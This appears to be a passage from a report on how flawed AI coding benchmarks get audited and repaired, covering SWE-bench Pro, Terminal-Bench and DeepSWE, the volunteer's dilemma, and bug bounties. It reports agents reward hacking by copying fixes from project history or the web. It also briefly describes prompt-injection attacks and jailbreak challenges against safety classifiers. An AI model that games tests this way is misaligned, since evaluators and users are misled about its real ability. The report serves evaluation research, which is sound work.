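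In another task, a programmer had written an "is not one of" operator that did the same thing as "is one of", and the project's tests required this mistake. The project later fixed it, but Pro used the earlier tests. Those tests pass only if the operator returns "false" when checking whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so an agent that gets the logic right fails. The requirements lists were also a problem, because they often revealed details of the gold patch that no test checked.

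Someone else later audited the whole set, judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable, and raised the problem on the project's page. The auditor said nobody replied.

The maintainers were still updating the project. According to the news on the repository page, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, they sped up some very slow evaluations on 7 January and removed outdated tests on 9 February, including some that required the year to be 2025. As with SWE-bench, the faults they fixed were the kind that users run into.

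### Users patch their own copies

SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later commits from their environments in September 2025, the month SWE-bench Pro came out. Pro's environments had the same leak, and it was still there the following spring.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, chose the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark for its public dashboard of AI progress and found agents copying fixes from the project history or the web. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how CAIS hid the history, blocked access to GitHub, and published the repaired copy. CAIS also contributed its repairs to Harbor, a widely used framework for running agent benchmarks, but warned that the official Harbor copies might still expose the fixes.

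The leak did not seem to matter much at that point. On the repaired copy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7 percent, slightly more than the 53.4 percent Anthropic had reported, and GPT-5.4 scored 54.7 percent, less than the 57.7 percent OpenAI had reported. The setups differed somewhat, so neither gap precisely measures the leak's effect.

In late May a startup called Datacurve published a more systematic audit alongside its own benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from Pro and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests had rejected correct patches in 24 percent of the trials and accepted wrong ones in 8.5 percent, so about a third of the verdicts were wrong. If both figures are shares of all trials, as their sum suggests, Pro understated these models' average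 score by about 15 points.

These estimates are rough because the 900 or so trials covered only 30 tasks, and a bad test tends to spoil every attempt at its task. In the worst case, sampling error alone means the true share of wrong verdicts could be anywhere from about 16 to 49 percent. Datacurve also relied on the language model's verdicts without having people confirm them, and it had a rival benchmark to promote.

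Datacurve also found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 copied the fix from the project history in more than 12 percent of their reviewed attempts. These attempts accounted for about 25 percent of Opus 4.6's passes and about 18 percent of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never copied it. The finding is now a public issue on Pro's GitHub page.

Cursor, the company behind the agent-written browser, examined a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that an AI auditor read 731 of the model's trajectories without being told which had passed. (Reward hacking means earning a score without doing what the test is meant to measure.) The agent had found the fix on the web in 57 percent of the trajectories and in the project history in 9 percent. Of the successful attempts, 63 percent had retrieved the fix.

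Cursor then removed the history, cut off most network access and ran the test again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point. Jain notes that the size of these drops depends on the prompt, and that telling the model to work without stopping led to more attempts to find the answer.

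So copying is much more common than the drop in scores suggests. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points. If the model could not have solved any of those tasks itself, its score would have dropped to about 32 percent. It lost only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of them unaided. This may also be why Datacurve found Opus 4.6 copying in a quarter of its passes, even though closing the leaks barely lowered its score in Cursor's test.

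The leak changed Opus 4.6's score by less than a point, but it raised the score of a model two versions later by 14 points. Removing the later commits, as SWE-bench had done, would not have stopped most of the copying, which went through the web. Cursor did not have even that fix, because its copies of the environments predated it.

### The retraction

Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, launched an index of coding agents in May 2026 with a selection of hard Pro tasks as one of its three parts. It dropped the Pro tasks in mid-June because, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied solutions from the commit history. OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on the Pro tasks and between 64 and 84 on the other two parts. When DeepSWE replaced Pro, the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76,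 which put it ahead of Anthropic's agent with Opus 4.8.

OpenAI published its own audit on 8 July, a date confirmed by The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' failed and successful attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. In one review of those 286, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. That review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In a second review, five software engineers formed a view of each task before seeing the AI's analysis, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that roughly 30 percent of the benchmark is broken and retracts the recommendation.

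Some of the faults were tiny. In one task, according to The Decoder, the description called for a single space and the hidden test expected two. The engineers and the AI review differed most over tests that let incomplete solutions pass. These were the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1 percent according to the AI review. Both figures are lower than Gabor's complaint that lax tests were everywhere would suggest. The filter may have missed many lax tests, and nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely.

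The audit also casts doubt on the highest scores. About 23 to 25 percent of the benchmark's tasks, excluding those whose main fault was a lax test, were broken in ways that should mostly make an honest agent fail, which implies a ceiling of about 75 to 77 percent. Yet OpenAI reports that frontier models rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and Cursor measured 87.1 percent for Opus 4.8 with the leaks open. Unless the reviewers were too severe, some models probably passed tasks by copying, remembering or guessing. With the leaks closed, Cursor measured 73.0 percent for Opus 4.8, just under the ceiling.

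The retraction came 134 days after Gabor's post, but the post may not have caused it. OpenAI presents the audit as a follow-up to its work on Verified, and by July it could also have read Datacurve's results or noticed that Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro. Still, the delay shows how long a benchmark can keep its reputation after someone publishes specific, checkable faults in it. CAIS and Artificial Analysis both adopted Pro during those months.

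Developers also kept reporting Pro scores while warning readers about them. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April, it put an asterisk beside the Pro score to say that laboratories had seen evidence of memorization. Anthropic said in a footnote to its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that its own checks had flagged some problems. Readers could learn from these notes that the scores were doubtful, but not how doubtful.

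Ganhotra also complains that OpenAI published its finding without saying which tasks were broken, so Scale could not delete them and other developers could not recalculate their scores with those tasks excluded. Gabor, by contrast, had published a full list of results for 100 tasks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail, including a second score on the cleaner tasks wherever an audit has identified them. OpenAI's labels would have made that second score possible for Pro.

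### Terminal-Bench repairs 28 tasks

Terminal-Bench tests whether agents can complete tasks at a command line. Its developers checked version 2.0 more carefully than most benchmark developers do. People spent an average of three hours reviewing each task, and the developers had an AI agent try to cheat on every one.

Gabor audited the 89-task benchmark before turning to Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 rated how well the tests covered each task, and gave 15 tasks a poor or middling rating. Gabor then checked those 15 by hand, dismissed two as false alarms and left three to people with the right expertise. In one of the faulty tasks, an agent had to recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the current version. The finished files were in another folder, and the tests checked only the files' contents, so an agent could pass by copying them across. Gabor suggested that the maintainers release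 a version 2.1 that fixed only the faults, so that developers would have to rerun only the changed tasks.

The maintainers released such a version, 2.1, on 6 May 2026, with repairs to 28 tasks. Gabor is not among the people and companies they thank, so the audit may have played no part. They say many of the fixes began with user reports, most notably from Z.AI, a Chinese developer that had made its own corrected copy of the benchmark. That copy contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs.

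The release note from Terminal-Bench (2026) sorts the faults into three kinds. Nine tasks relied on something online that had since changed. Eight did not allow enough time or computing power for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. In others, the instructions and the tests did not match. For example, one task required a query in one database program's dialect but tested it in another's. All three kinds of fault make capable agents fail, and most agents' scores rose once the faults were removed. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 points.

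Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, compared 19 agents on the two versions and found that their order hardly changed. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.958. For $n$ agents, where agent $i$ moves $d_i$ places, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A value of 1 means no agent changed rank. With 19 agents and no ties, 0.958 means the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved by one or two places. Moves of this size could change which agent comes first, but they would not turn a weak agent into a strong one.

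Faults in nearly a third of the tasks therefore matter for some questions but not others. Someone choosing between two agents that are far apart would have made the same choice with version 2.0. Someone who wanted to know how much work agents can do unaided, or whether a model had reached a level of ability that calls for extra safeguards, could have relied on a score that was 12 points too low. The faults also cost money. On the repaired tasks, 28.8 percent of the tokens that version 2.0 had attributed to failed attempts were used on work that version 2.1 confirms is solvable.

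The testers' choice of agent software affected accuracy more than any of the repairs did. When Buchanan and colleagues kept the same OpenAI model but replaced OpenAI's own agent software with Terminus-2, a plainer alternative, accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap, so the model had mostly been running out of time.

The Terminal-Bench rankings stayed stable because the faults hurt most agents similarly. In contrast, only some models exploit the leak in SWE-bench and Pro. Jain lists the scores of 18 model configurations on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, before and after closing the leaks. Composer 2.5 falls from ninth place to last, and Opus 4.6 at its maximum setting climbs from fifteenth to eighth. The Spearman correlation between the two lists is only about 0.76. Some of the difference from Terminal-Bench arises because these 18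 scores are close together, so small changes move a configuration several places. Still, readers can infer little about rankings from a count of faulty tasks unless they also know which models the faults favor.

### DeepSWE gets an audit in its first week

Datacurve promoted DeepSWE as free of the problems it had found in Pro. The company wrote the 113 tasks from scratch instead of collecting old fixes, and released the data, the harness and the trajectories. In its own audit of 30 DeepSWE tasks, the tests accepted wrong patches 0.3 percent of the time and rejected correct ones 1.1 percent of the time.

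By 31 May, less than a week after the release, June Kim had tried a simpler check. Each task comes with a reference solution, so Kim ran every solution through the tests meant to grade it. *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) reports that all 113 failed. Because every solution failed, Kim suspected a single cause, and found that the rented computer lacked a component of Docker. After Kim installed it, 109 solutions passed and four still failed, even when Kim ran each one alone.

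The check took under an hour and cost less than a dollar because it involved no AI model. Kim said that the four tasks might be badly made, their tests might give different results from one run to the next, or outside software they depend on might have changed since the release, and left it to the maintainers to find out which. Datacurve could have missed the problem in its own audit, since a random sample of 30 tasks has about a 29 percent chance of containing none of the four.

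Kim also looked at Datacurve's claim that DeepSWE's plain harness did as well as the companies' own agent software. Datacurve based the claim on ten tasks, each run once, which is too few to support a comparison in either direction.

In June Datacurve released version 1.1. According to the announcement from DeepSWE (2026), the release addressed problems from changes in outside software and removed unreliable tests from some tasks. These were two of the three causes Kim had suggested, but it is unclear whether Kim's report prompted the work. The new version also grades each patch in a fresh environment, so an agent can no longer tamper with the software that grades it.

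In the same announcement, Datacurve addressed a doubt about its original environments. VentureBeat had reported that they contained only the starting version of each project, with no later fix to find. DeepSWE acknowledged that an agent could in principle have found a similar feature if the project had added one since. Datacurve searched the projects for such features as of 5 June and found none. In the new version, most scores changed by only a few points and the order at the top stayed the same, though Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 9.1 points.

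### Why some reports led to repairs

Terminal-Bench's maintainers were still working on it and wanted reports. Pro's maintainers were making small repairs at the start of the year, but the person who reported that up to a quarter of the tasks were unsolvable got no answer. It is hard to say how much of this was neglect. Maintainers can simply delete an outdated test, but to repair 200 ambiguous tasks they have to rewrite the descriptions or tests, rebuild the environments and ask every developer to rerun their models.

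Maintainers have much less work to do when a finding comes with a fix. Z.AI gave Terminal-Bench's maintainers corrected tasks that they could compare with their own. CAIS also had a working fix for Pro's leak, but it published the fix in its own copy and in Harbor, so anyone who downloaded the original from Scale still got the leak. Datacurve offered users a finished replacement, which let Artificial Analysis leave Pro without waiting for anyone to fix it.

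The auditor's standing seems to have affected Pro's reputation more than the quality of the evidence did. Gabor's warning was public, specific and largely in line with what OpenAI later found. OpenAI's audit was bigger, with five engineers on every flagged task, and it came from the company whose recommendation had helped make Pro a standard. It therefore got trade press coverage that Gabor's post was unlikely to get. Kim also lacked OpenAI's standing, but anyone who doubted the result could repeat it for a dollar, and the four failing answer keys were hard to dispute.

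Those who acted fastest had a reason to act. Artificial Analysis sells its judgment about models, and a score of 31 for an agent that did well everywhere else made its index look wrong. OpenAI uses coding scores to help decide whether a model is safe to release, though it also benefited commercially from retiring a test on which its rivals' models could copy the answers. A developer whose score benefits from a leak has a reason to ignore it, but Cursor published the leak's effect on its own model, in an article that also recommends tests built from private code, such as its own CursorBench.

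Three benchmarks are too few to separate these influences, especially since Terminal-Bench had nearly all of them at once. If one was decisive, the most likely one is an active maintainer, because Z.AI's ready-made fix would have remained one more private copy if nobody had merged it.

Repairing a benchmark helps the people who use its scores only if those scores come from the repaired version. According to the version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, Artificial Analysis added Terminal-Bench 2.1 to the index in August, three months after that version was released, and replaced it with a harder version in September. It added DeepSWE 1.1 in September and dropped DeepSWE in October. Each repaired version counted towards the index for about a month.

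FrontierCode, from Cognition, another maker of coding agents, replaced DeepSWE. Artificial Analysis now uses a version with 132 private tasks and gives no credit for an attempt if its checks find that the agent looked up the original fix, so it has acted on the lesson of Pro's leak. But outsiders cannot run the reference solutions through the tests the way Kim did with DeepSWE's for less than a dollar.

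## Why anyone checks

June Kim's check of DeepSWE took under an hour and cost less than a dollar, and it helped everyone who used the benchmark. Economists call this kind of work a public good. The person who checks an artifact spends all the time and money and can't easily charge other users for the result. So each user would prefer that someone else check it, and the artifact goes unchecked if they all wait.

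### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this kind of situation as a game. Suppose $n$ people use an artifact. Each gains $b$ if at least one of them checks it, and anyone who checks loses $c$, which is less than $b$. They all decide at the same time, without talking to each other.

Checking pays if everyone else is going to wait, and waiting pays if anyone else is going to check, so neither choice is always best. In the symmetric equilibrium, all players behave alike and none can do better by changing. Let $w$ be the probability that each of them waits. Someone who checks gets $b-c$ for certain. Someone who waits gets $b$ unless the other $n-1$ people all wait too, which is worth $b(1-w^{n-1})$ on average. The two must be equal, because otherwise everyone would choose the better one:

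$$b-c=b\,(1-w^{n-1}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

The artifact goes unchecked if all $n$ people wait, which has probability

$$w^n=\left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}.$$

If a check costs a fifth of what each person gains from it, the results are:

| Potential checkers | Chance that a given person checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
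| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

An artifact is more likely to go unchecked when more people could check it, even though the average number of checks is about 1.6 in every row. Two people can make at most two checks, so they can average 1.6 only if they rarely make none. With 100 people, the number varies more by chance, and is sometimes four and sometimes zero.

In a large crowd, the chance that nobody checks is close to $c/b$, the ratio of the effort of checking to the benefit of having it done. Making a check easier therefore lowers that chance, while attracting more readers doesn't help. Diekmann also found that the players' expected gain is no greater than if each had done the job. There was a definite answer to what a rational player should do only when the players could talk to each other. People who use the same benchmark could do this by announcing what they are about to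 check.

The model may overestimate how often people do expensive checks, because it assumes that $b$ is larger than $c$. Suppose a check would take $2,000 worth of someone's time and save each of 1,000 users $100. The users would gain $100,000 in total, but no single user has a reason to do the check. Many public artifacts are probably in this position. Repeating an ICSE paper's results took about 46 hours of skilled work per success, and that work is worth more than most readers would gain from knowing the paper is right.

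### Volunteers in experiments

People in experiments don't behave quite as the model predicts. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all. Adding some randomness to people's decisions can explain this. If everyone has a small chance of volunteering for reasons outside the model, a large group will nearly always contain someone who does. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) describes the same pattern in the experimental literature. It also analyzes a version of the game in which effort makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In that version, a larger group can either help or hurt.

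Some people like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to all but one member of each group. Anyone with the money could then give up a small sum so that the member left out got most of $10 too. Only one volunteer was needed. Between 15 and 36 percent of people volunteered as soon as they could, which made them more likely to have to pay. When helping cost $1, naming the donor in front of the room raised this share from 22 to 36 percent. When it cost $4, the share rose only from 15 to 19 percent.

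Even at 15 percent, a large group will almost certainly include someone of this type. Ten random people have a 20 percent chance of including none, but 50 people have a chance of about 3 in 10,000. Bergstrom and colleagues think such people help explain how Linux and Wikipedia get built.

The best evidence from a real workplace is a field experiment with more than 2,000 online workers. *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) describes how the experimenters paid people to rate user comments, then asked each team for a volunteer to rate 30 more. If anyone agreed, the whole team got a bonus of €0.90. Between 51 and 55 percent of workers volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. The ratings were for research on hate speech. When the experimenters told other workers that the extra task had no purpose beyond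 the pay, people in larger teams volunteered less. Workers who expected somebody else to volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of what the model predicts.

These results suggest that Diekmann's model is too pessimistic about large groups, at least when the job is easy. But the experimenters asked each person directly, anyone could do the task, and it took a few minutes or cost a few dollars. Nobody asks most readers of a benchmark to check it, and few of them could. Cost also mattered a lot in the experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues. Among people who knew they were the only possible helper and would stay anonymous, 21 percent refused when helping cost $1 and 40 percent refused when it cost $4. For an artifact that takes a week to check, the relevant $n$ counts only the few people with the skill and a free week.

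### When the first finder wins

The dilemma disappears when the person who finds an error gains something the others don't, such as a prize, a publication or attention, because waiting then means losing the reward to somebody else.

Suppose the first finder receives $r$, an error exists with probability $e$, and $m$ equally able people look for it. If any of them would find it, each can expect to win $er/m$. More people will join until this falls to the cost of looking, so

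$$m\approx\frac{er}{c}.$$

If the reward for finding an error is $10,000, the chance that there is one is 30 percent, and checking takes $500 worth of work, about six people will check. If the chance is 2 percent, the expected reward is $200 and nobody will. A reward for errors therefore draws people to artifacts that look faulty and leaves those with a good reputation unchecked. It also pays nothing to someone who checks carefully and finds no error.

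The three agent-written programs that drew large audiences are consistent with this explanation. Readers reported a fault in each within about two days, when showing that Sakana's or Cursor's launch had gone wrong was bound to attract attention. Reporting HAL's doubled costs offered no such reward, and the error stayed on the leaderboard for eleven months.

### Six motives

Most auditors don't state why they chose a target, so we have to infer their motives from what they stood to gain. Many had more than one motive.

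| Motive | Example | What it tends to find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic publication | The York University team on SWE-bench | Large faults in famous benchmarks | Sound artifacts and obscure ones |
| A rival product | Datacurve on SWE-bench Pro | Faults that the rival claims to avoid | Faults that both products share |
| A developer's own scores | Z.AI on Terminal-Bench | Faults that lower scores | Faults that raise scores |
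| Reputation | Artificial Analysis on its coding index | Results that look wrong | Errors that look plausible |
| Curiosity | Regehr on the C compiler | Surprising faults | Routine follow-up |
| A maintainer's duty | Lean's volunteers on the Riemann proof | Faults in what the project has to vouch for | Anything outside the project |

This helps explain the order in which people found SWE-bench's faults. OpenAI worried that the benchmark understated what its models could do, and its first audit dealt with vague issues and unfair tests. Developers had little reason to look for tests that passed wrong patches, since those tests improved their scores. Academics found most of them, because evidence that a benchmark overstates everyone's results is worth publishing.

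Academics have less reason to maintain what they audit. A team can publish a finding that 20 percent of passing patches are wrong, but it gets little credit for spending the next year repairing the tests. Curiosity is an even less dependable motive, and Regehr was not curious enough to study the repaired compiler.

Maintainers are the most likely to record that something is sound, because others are waiting for their verdict. The volunteers who certified Alpöge's proof would have had to announce a result even if the proof had failed. Benchmark maintainers are in a more awkward position, because any serious fault reflects on their own work.

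Some checks happen as part of work the checker has to do anyway. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that governments in Europe used to justify austerity. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to reproduce it for a class assignment and found an error in a crucial spreadsheet, as Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* recounts. Herndon already had to spend time on the assignment, so checking this particular paper added almost no work.

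### Findings by interested parties

Datacurve had a benchmark to promote when it reported that about a third of SWE-bench Pro's verdicts were wrong. The strength of that report as evidence depends partly on how likely Datacurve would have been to publish such a claim if Pro had been sound.

An interested party's evidence can be nearly as good as anyone's, provided that others can check it. As an invented example, suppose a benchmark has a 30 percent chance of being badly flawed, and a rival would attack it 90 percent of the time if it were flawed and 45 percent of the time if it were sound. An attack then raises the chance that it is flawed only to 46 percent. But if outsiders can easily test the accusation, a false one would embarrass the rival. If the rival would therefore attack a sound benchmark only 5 percent of the time, an attack raises the chance to 89 percent.

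Datacurve's claim that agents could copy fixes from Pro's project history was easy to check, and Cursor later measured the effect. Datacurve's estimate of wrong verdicts was harder to confirm, though OpenAI's audit gave it some support. The comparison favoring DeepSWE was the weakest claim, because Datacurve chose the method, applied it to its own product and had the most to gain from the result.

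A finding deserves more trust when it hurts whoever reports it. Cursor, for example, reported that its own model lost more points than Claude Opus 4.8 once the leaks were closed. But self-interest can still affect what an auditor chooses to measure or recommend, and Cursor's article recommended private tests like its own.

Hostile auditors keep looking when neutral ones would stop. Researchers at Cohere investigated the Chatbot Arena because they suspected it of treating Cohere's models unfairly, and few outsiders would have collected thousands of comparisons to find out. LMArena had an equally strong reason to look for mistakes in the study, and found some.

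### Bounties and public challenges

Companies can also pay strangers to look for faults. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which OpenAI co-wrote, recommended this. In April 2023, OpenAI launched a bounty for ordinary security flaws. By the next day people had found 14, with an average payout of $1,287.50, according to Fortune (2023). Most rewards were between $200 and $300.

Anthropic has run the best-documented tests of this kind, on filters meant to stop people from getting dangerous information out of its models. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two rounds. In the first, the company invited people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, and none found such a method.

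The second round was open to anyone for a week in February 2025. It had eight questions and used an updated system that refused fewer harmless requests. Two days after the start, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single general method. Four entrants finished, all on the sixth or seventh day, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

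About 14,000 people tried the system, and 339 of them got past at least one question. Those 339 spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Anthropic paid about $15 for each of those hours, and nearly all of the 339 earned nothing, so a first-finder prize is a cheap way to buy attention. Anthropic added the prizes after the launch, so some people were clearly willing to try without one. The page doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the challenge.

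The first round shows that an absence of reported breaks is much stronger evidence when somebody measures the effort behind it. The failure of 183 people over 3,000 hours is real evidence that the prototype was hard to beat, but limited evidence about later versions. The updated system was beaten after a week, though the two rounds differed in too many ways to show which system was stronger.

OpenAI ran a similar contest from April to June 2026 (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). It offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all five of its biological safety questions with a single prompt, and could give smaller awards for partial success. Participants had to apply.

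In March OpenAI (2026) had also opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't count as security flaws. An outsider might show, for example, that text planted on a web page can take over somebody's AI agent and make it leak private information. The attack has to work at least half the time. This keeps the company from spending time on flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which could do a lot of harm across millions of users. The top reward is $7,500, according to *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

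None of the categories OpenAI lists covers a false claim in a published document. Someone who discovers that an announced benchmark score is wrong, or that a safety report misdescribes a test, has no obvious way to collect a bounty. Bounties could be extended to such claims at little cost. A company might offer $5,000 to the first person who shows that a figure in its release notes doesn't follow from the published logs. Readers could then consider both the offer and any payouts when judging the figure.

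### Permission to test

People who download a benchmark can usually look for faults in it without asking anyone. Testing a model that runs only on the developer's computers requires an account, which the developer can close. Anderljung and colleagues argue that people who look for flaws in good faith need legal protection from liability and retaliation, and they recommend safe harbors, rules that exempt such work from penalties. Without safe harbors, they expect evaluators to stick to routine checklists, because an honest mistake during more adventurous testing could get them into trouble. Anderljung and colleagues also want standard contracts, so that companies can't impose unreasonable secrecy terms.

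In March 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre, who later led the study of Hugging Face's download records, proposed a safe harbor for independent AI researchers. Developers would promise not to sue people who tested models in good faith and disclosed flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts for it. The second promise matters because a company can stop research that depends on its servers by suspending accounts, without going to court. The group also suggested that independent bodies help decide who qualifies, so that companies couldn't favor friendly researchers.

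The programs OpenAI and Anthropic have since set up cover only part of this. OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The company runs private campaigns for some of these and invites researchers to apply. Anthropic made its own bounty invite-only in May 2025, according to the company's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Companies have a fair reason to vet people who will probe for biological weapons advice, but these invitations protect only the people who receive them, and a company may not invite a critic it dislikes.

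### Paying for the check instead of the error

Malte Elson of the University of Bern and Ruben Arslan of the University of Leipzig launched a program called ERROR in February 2024 to pay people for finding mistakes in published science. Horizons' *PEER REVIEW* (2024) reports that authors who submit their own papers receive 250 Swiss francs and that the reward for a mistake is 250 to 2,000 francs. Science Surf's *A bug bounty program in science*, quoting *Nature*, instead reports that reviewers receive up to 1,000 francs for each paper they check, plus a bonus for errors, up to 2,500.

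Unlike ordinary bounties, the second arrangement pays reviewers even if they find nothing, so they have a reason to examine papers that look sound, and readers learn about those that pass. It is also expensive. ERROR started with 250,000 francs. At 1,000 francs for the reviewer and 250 for the authors, that would pay for 200 papers if none contained an error, and fewer if some did. Elson was still presenting the program at a seminar in April 2026, according to the *Global metascience seminar monitor* (2026).

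Authors have to volunteer their papers for ERROR, so its sample is probably better than the literature as a whole. An author who suspects a result is wrong has little reason to submit the paper for 250 francs.

A funder with a question of its own can get around this. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to know whether AI could predict which studies are trustworthy, and needed data on which ones hold up. The resulting project, SCORE, began in 2019. Its 865 researchers analyzed 3,900 social science papers and replicated 164 of the studies, according to The New York Times (2026). The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) announced the results in April. The project's members could check papers that hadn't raised suspicion, so their results are more useful for estimating error rates than a collection of individual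 exposés. No AI benchmark has had a comparable project.

Some conferences offer recognition instead of money. At ICSE and similar conferences, volunteers try out the software that authors submit with their papers and award a badge if it passes. The badge mainly gives authors a reason to write proper instructions. The volunteers get little beyond a line on their résumés, so they can't be expected to spend 46 hours on each package, and a badge shows only that somebody got the software to work at the time.

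Machine-learning researchers have also organized reproducibility challenges since 2018. Participants, many of them students taking a course, choose a conference paper, try to repeat its results and write up what happened. As with Herndon's assignment, the students need a project anyway. The challenges also accept reports of successful reproductions, which academic journals seldom publish. But students choose papers they can afford to repeat, so the most expensive AI results are the least likely to be checked this way.

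### Floods of weak reports

Rewards also attract people who have found nothing. The clearest case is curl, a free program for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes what happened in *The pressure* and earlier posts. The project began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019. *curl bug-bounty stats* gives the rates as roughly $500 for a minor flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a serious one. By January 2026, when Stenberg ended the bounty, it had paid more than $100,000 and led to the confirmation of 87 vulnerabilities.

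For years, somewhat more than 15 percent of reports described real flaws. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent, as people submitted AI-generated reports they had not verified. Maintainers who had read six or seven reports for each real flaw now had to read more than 20.

Such reports can be worth sending even when they are unlikely to earn a reward. A 1 percent chance at $500 is worth $5, and a chatbot can write a plausible report in a minute. If the report is wrong, the sender loses almost nothing, but a maintainer may need hours to prove it wrong. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, curl's maintainers concluded that the rewards were tempting people to invent flaws.

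Stenberg had tried milder remedies. According to LWN, he added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, and after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Others suggested charging a small fee per report to make hopeless ones unprofitable. Stenberg rejected this because international payments and refunds are a burden to administer and a fee would also put off some people with real findings.

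The bounty may not be entirely to blame. Figures from HackerOne, the company that hosted it, showed no similar rise at other open-source projects that paid for flaws, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Later events also suggest that money was not the main cause. Reports dropped at first. By April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), junk reports had stopped being a problem, even though almost every report now involved AI. Later in the spring, curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate, and their quality was higher than ever. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the October release would fix 22 flaws, none of which the project was paying for, and that one was significant enough to bring the release forward.

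So curl could attract good reports without a bounty, at least once better tools were available. Few AI artifacts are sure to get the same attention. curl is on almost everyone's phone, and a security researcher gains standing by finding a flaw in it.

Good reports created a different problem by taking up almost all of Stenberg's working time, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours. Somebody still had to confirm each flaw, fix it and explain it to the public. He asked companies that rely on curl to pay for more developers, though he didn't expect much to change.

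Even the largest companies have struggled to sort reports. In August, *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) described how a valuable report to Apple got lost among the weak ones. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its open-source software. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that, according to Google, the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, it is asking researchers to use its other reward programs, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects.

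## Checking done by AI

People have used language models to flood curl with weak reports, but the models can also check artifacts that nobody has time to read. In 2026 several research groups began using them to search benchmarks for errors. A model can read a 500-task benchmark for a few hundred dollars, but somebody still has to decide whether each reported error is real and, if it is, repair the task.

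### How Auto Benchmark Audit works

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these projects. Its tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, needs only a benchmark's name and web address and works in two stages.

To collect the evidence, an agent first downloads the benchmark's code, data and paper, works out what counts as one task, and writes a script that lists every task in the same format. Each entry contains the instructions and shows where to find the reference answer and the tests. The shared format lets the next stage handle a multiple-choice question and a SWE-bench task in the same way.

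A second agent, the auditor, then examines the tasks one at a time, starting afresh for each. It must open the files and cite one for every claim. It looks for unclear or incomplete instructions, a computing environment that conflicts with the instructions, and tests or answer keys that are unfair or wrong. It also suggests a repair. In static mode the auditor sees only the task, while in trajectory mode it also reads the records of agents' attempts.

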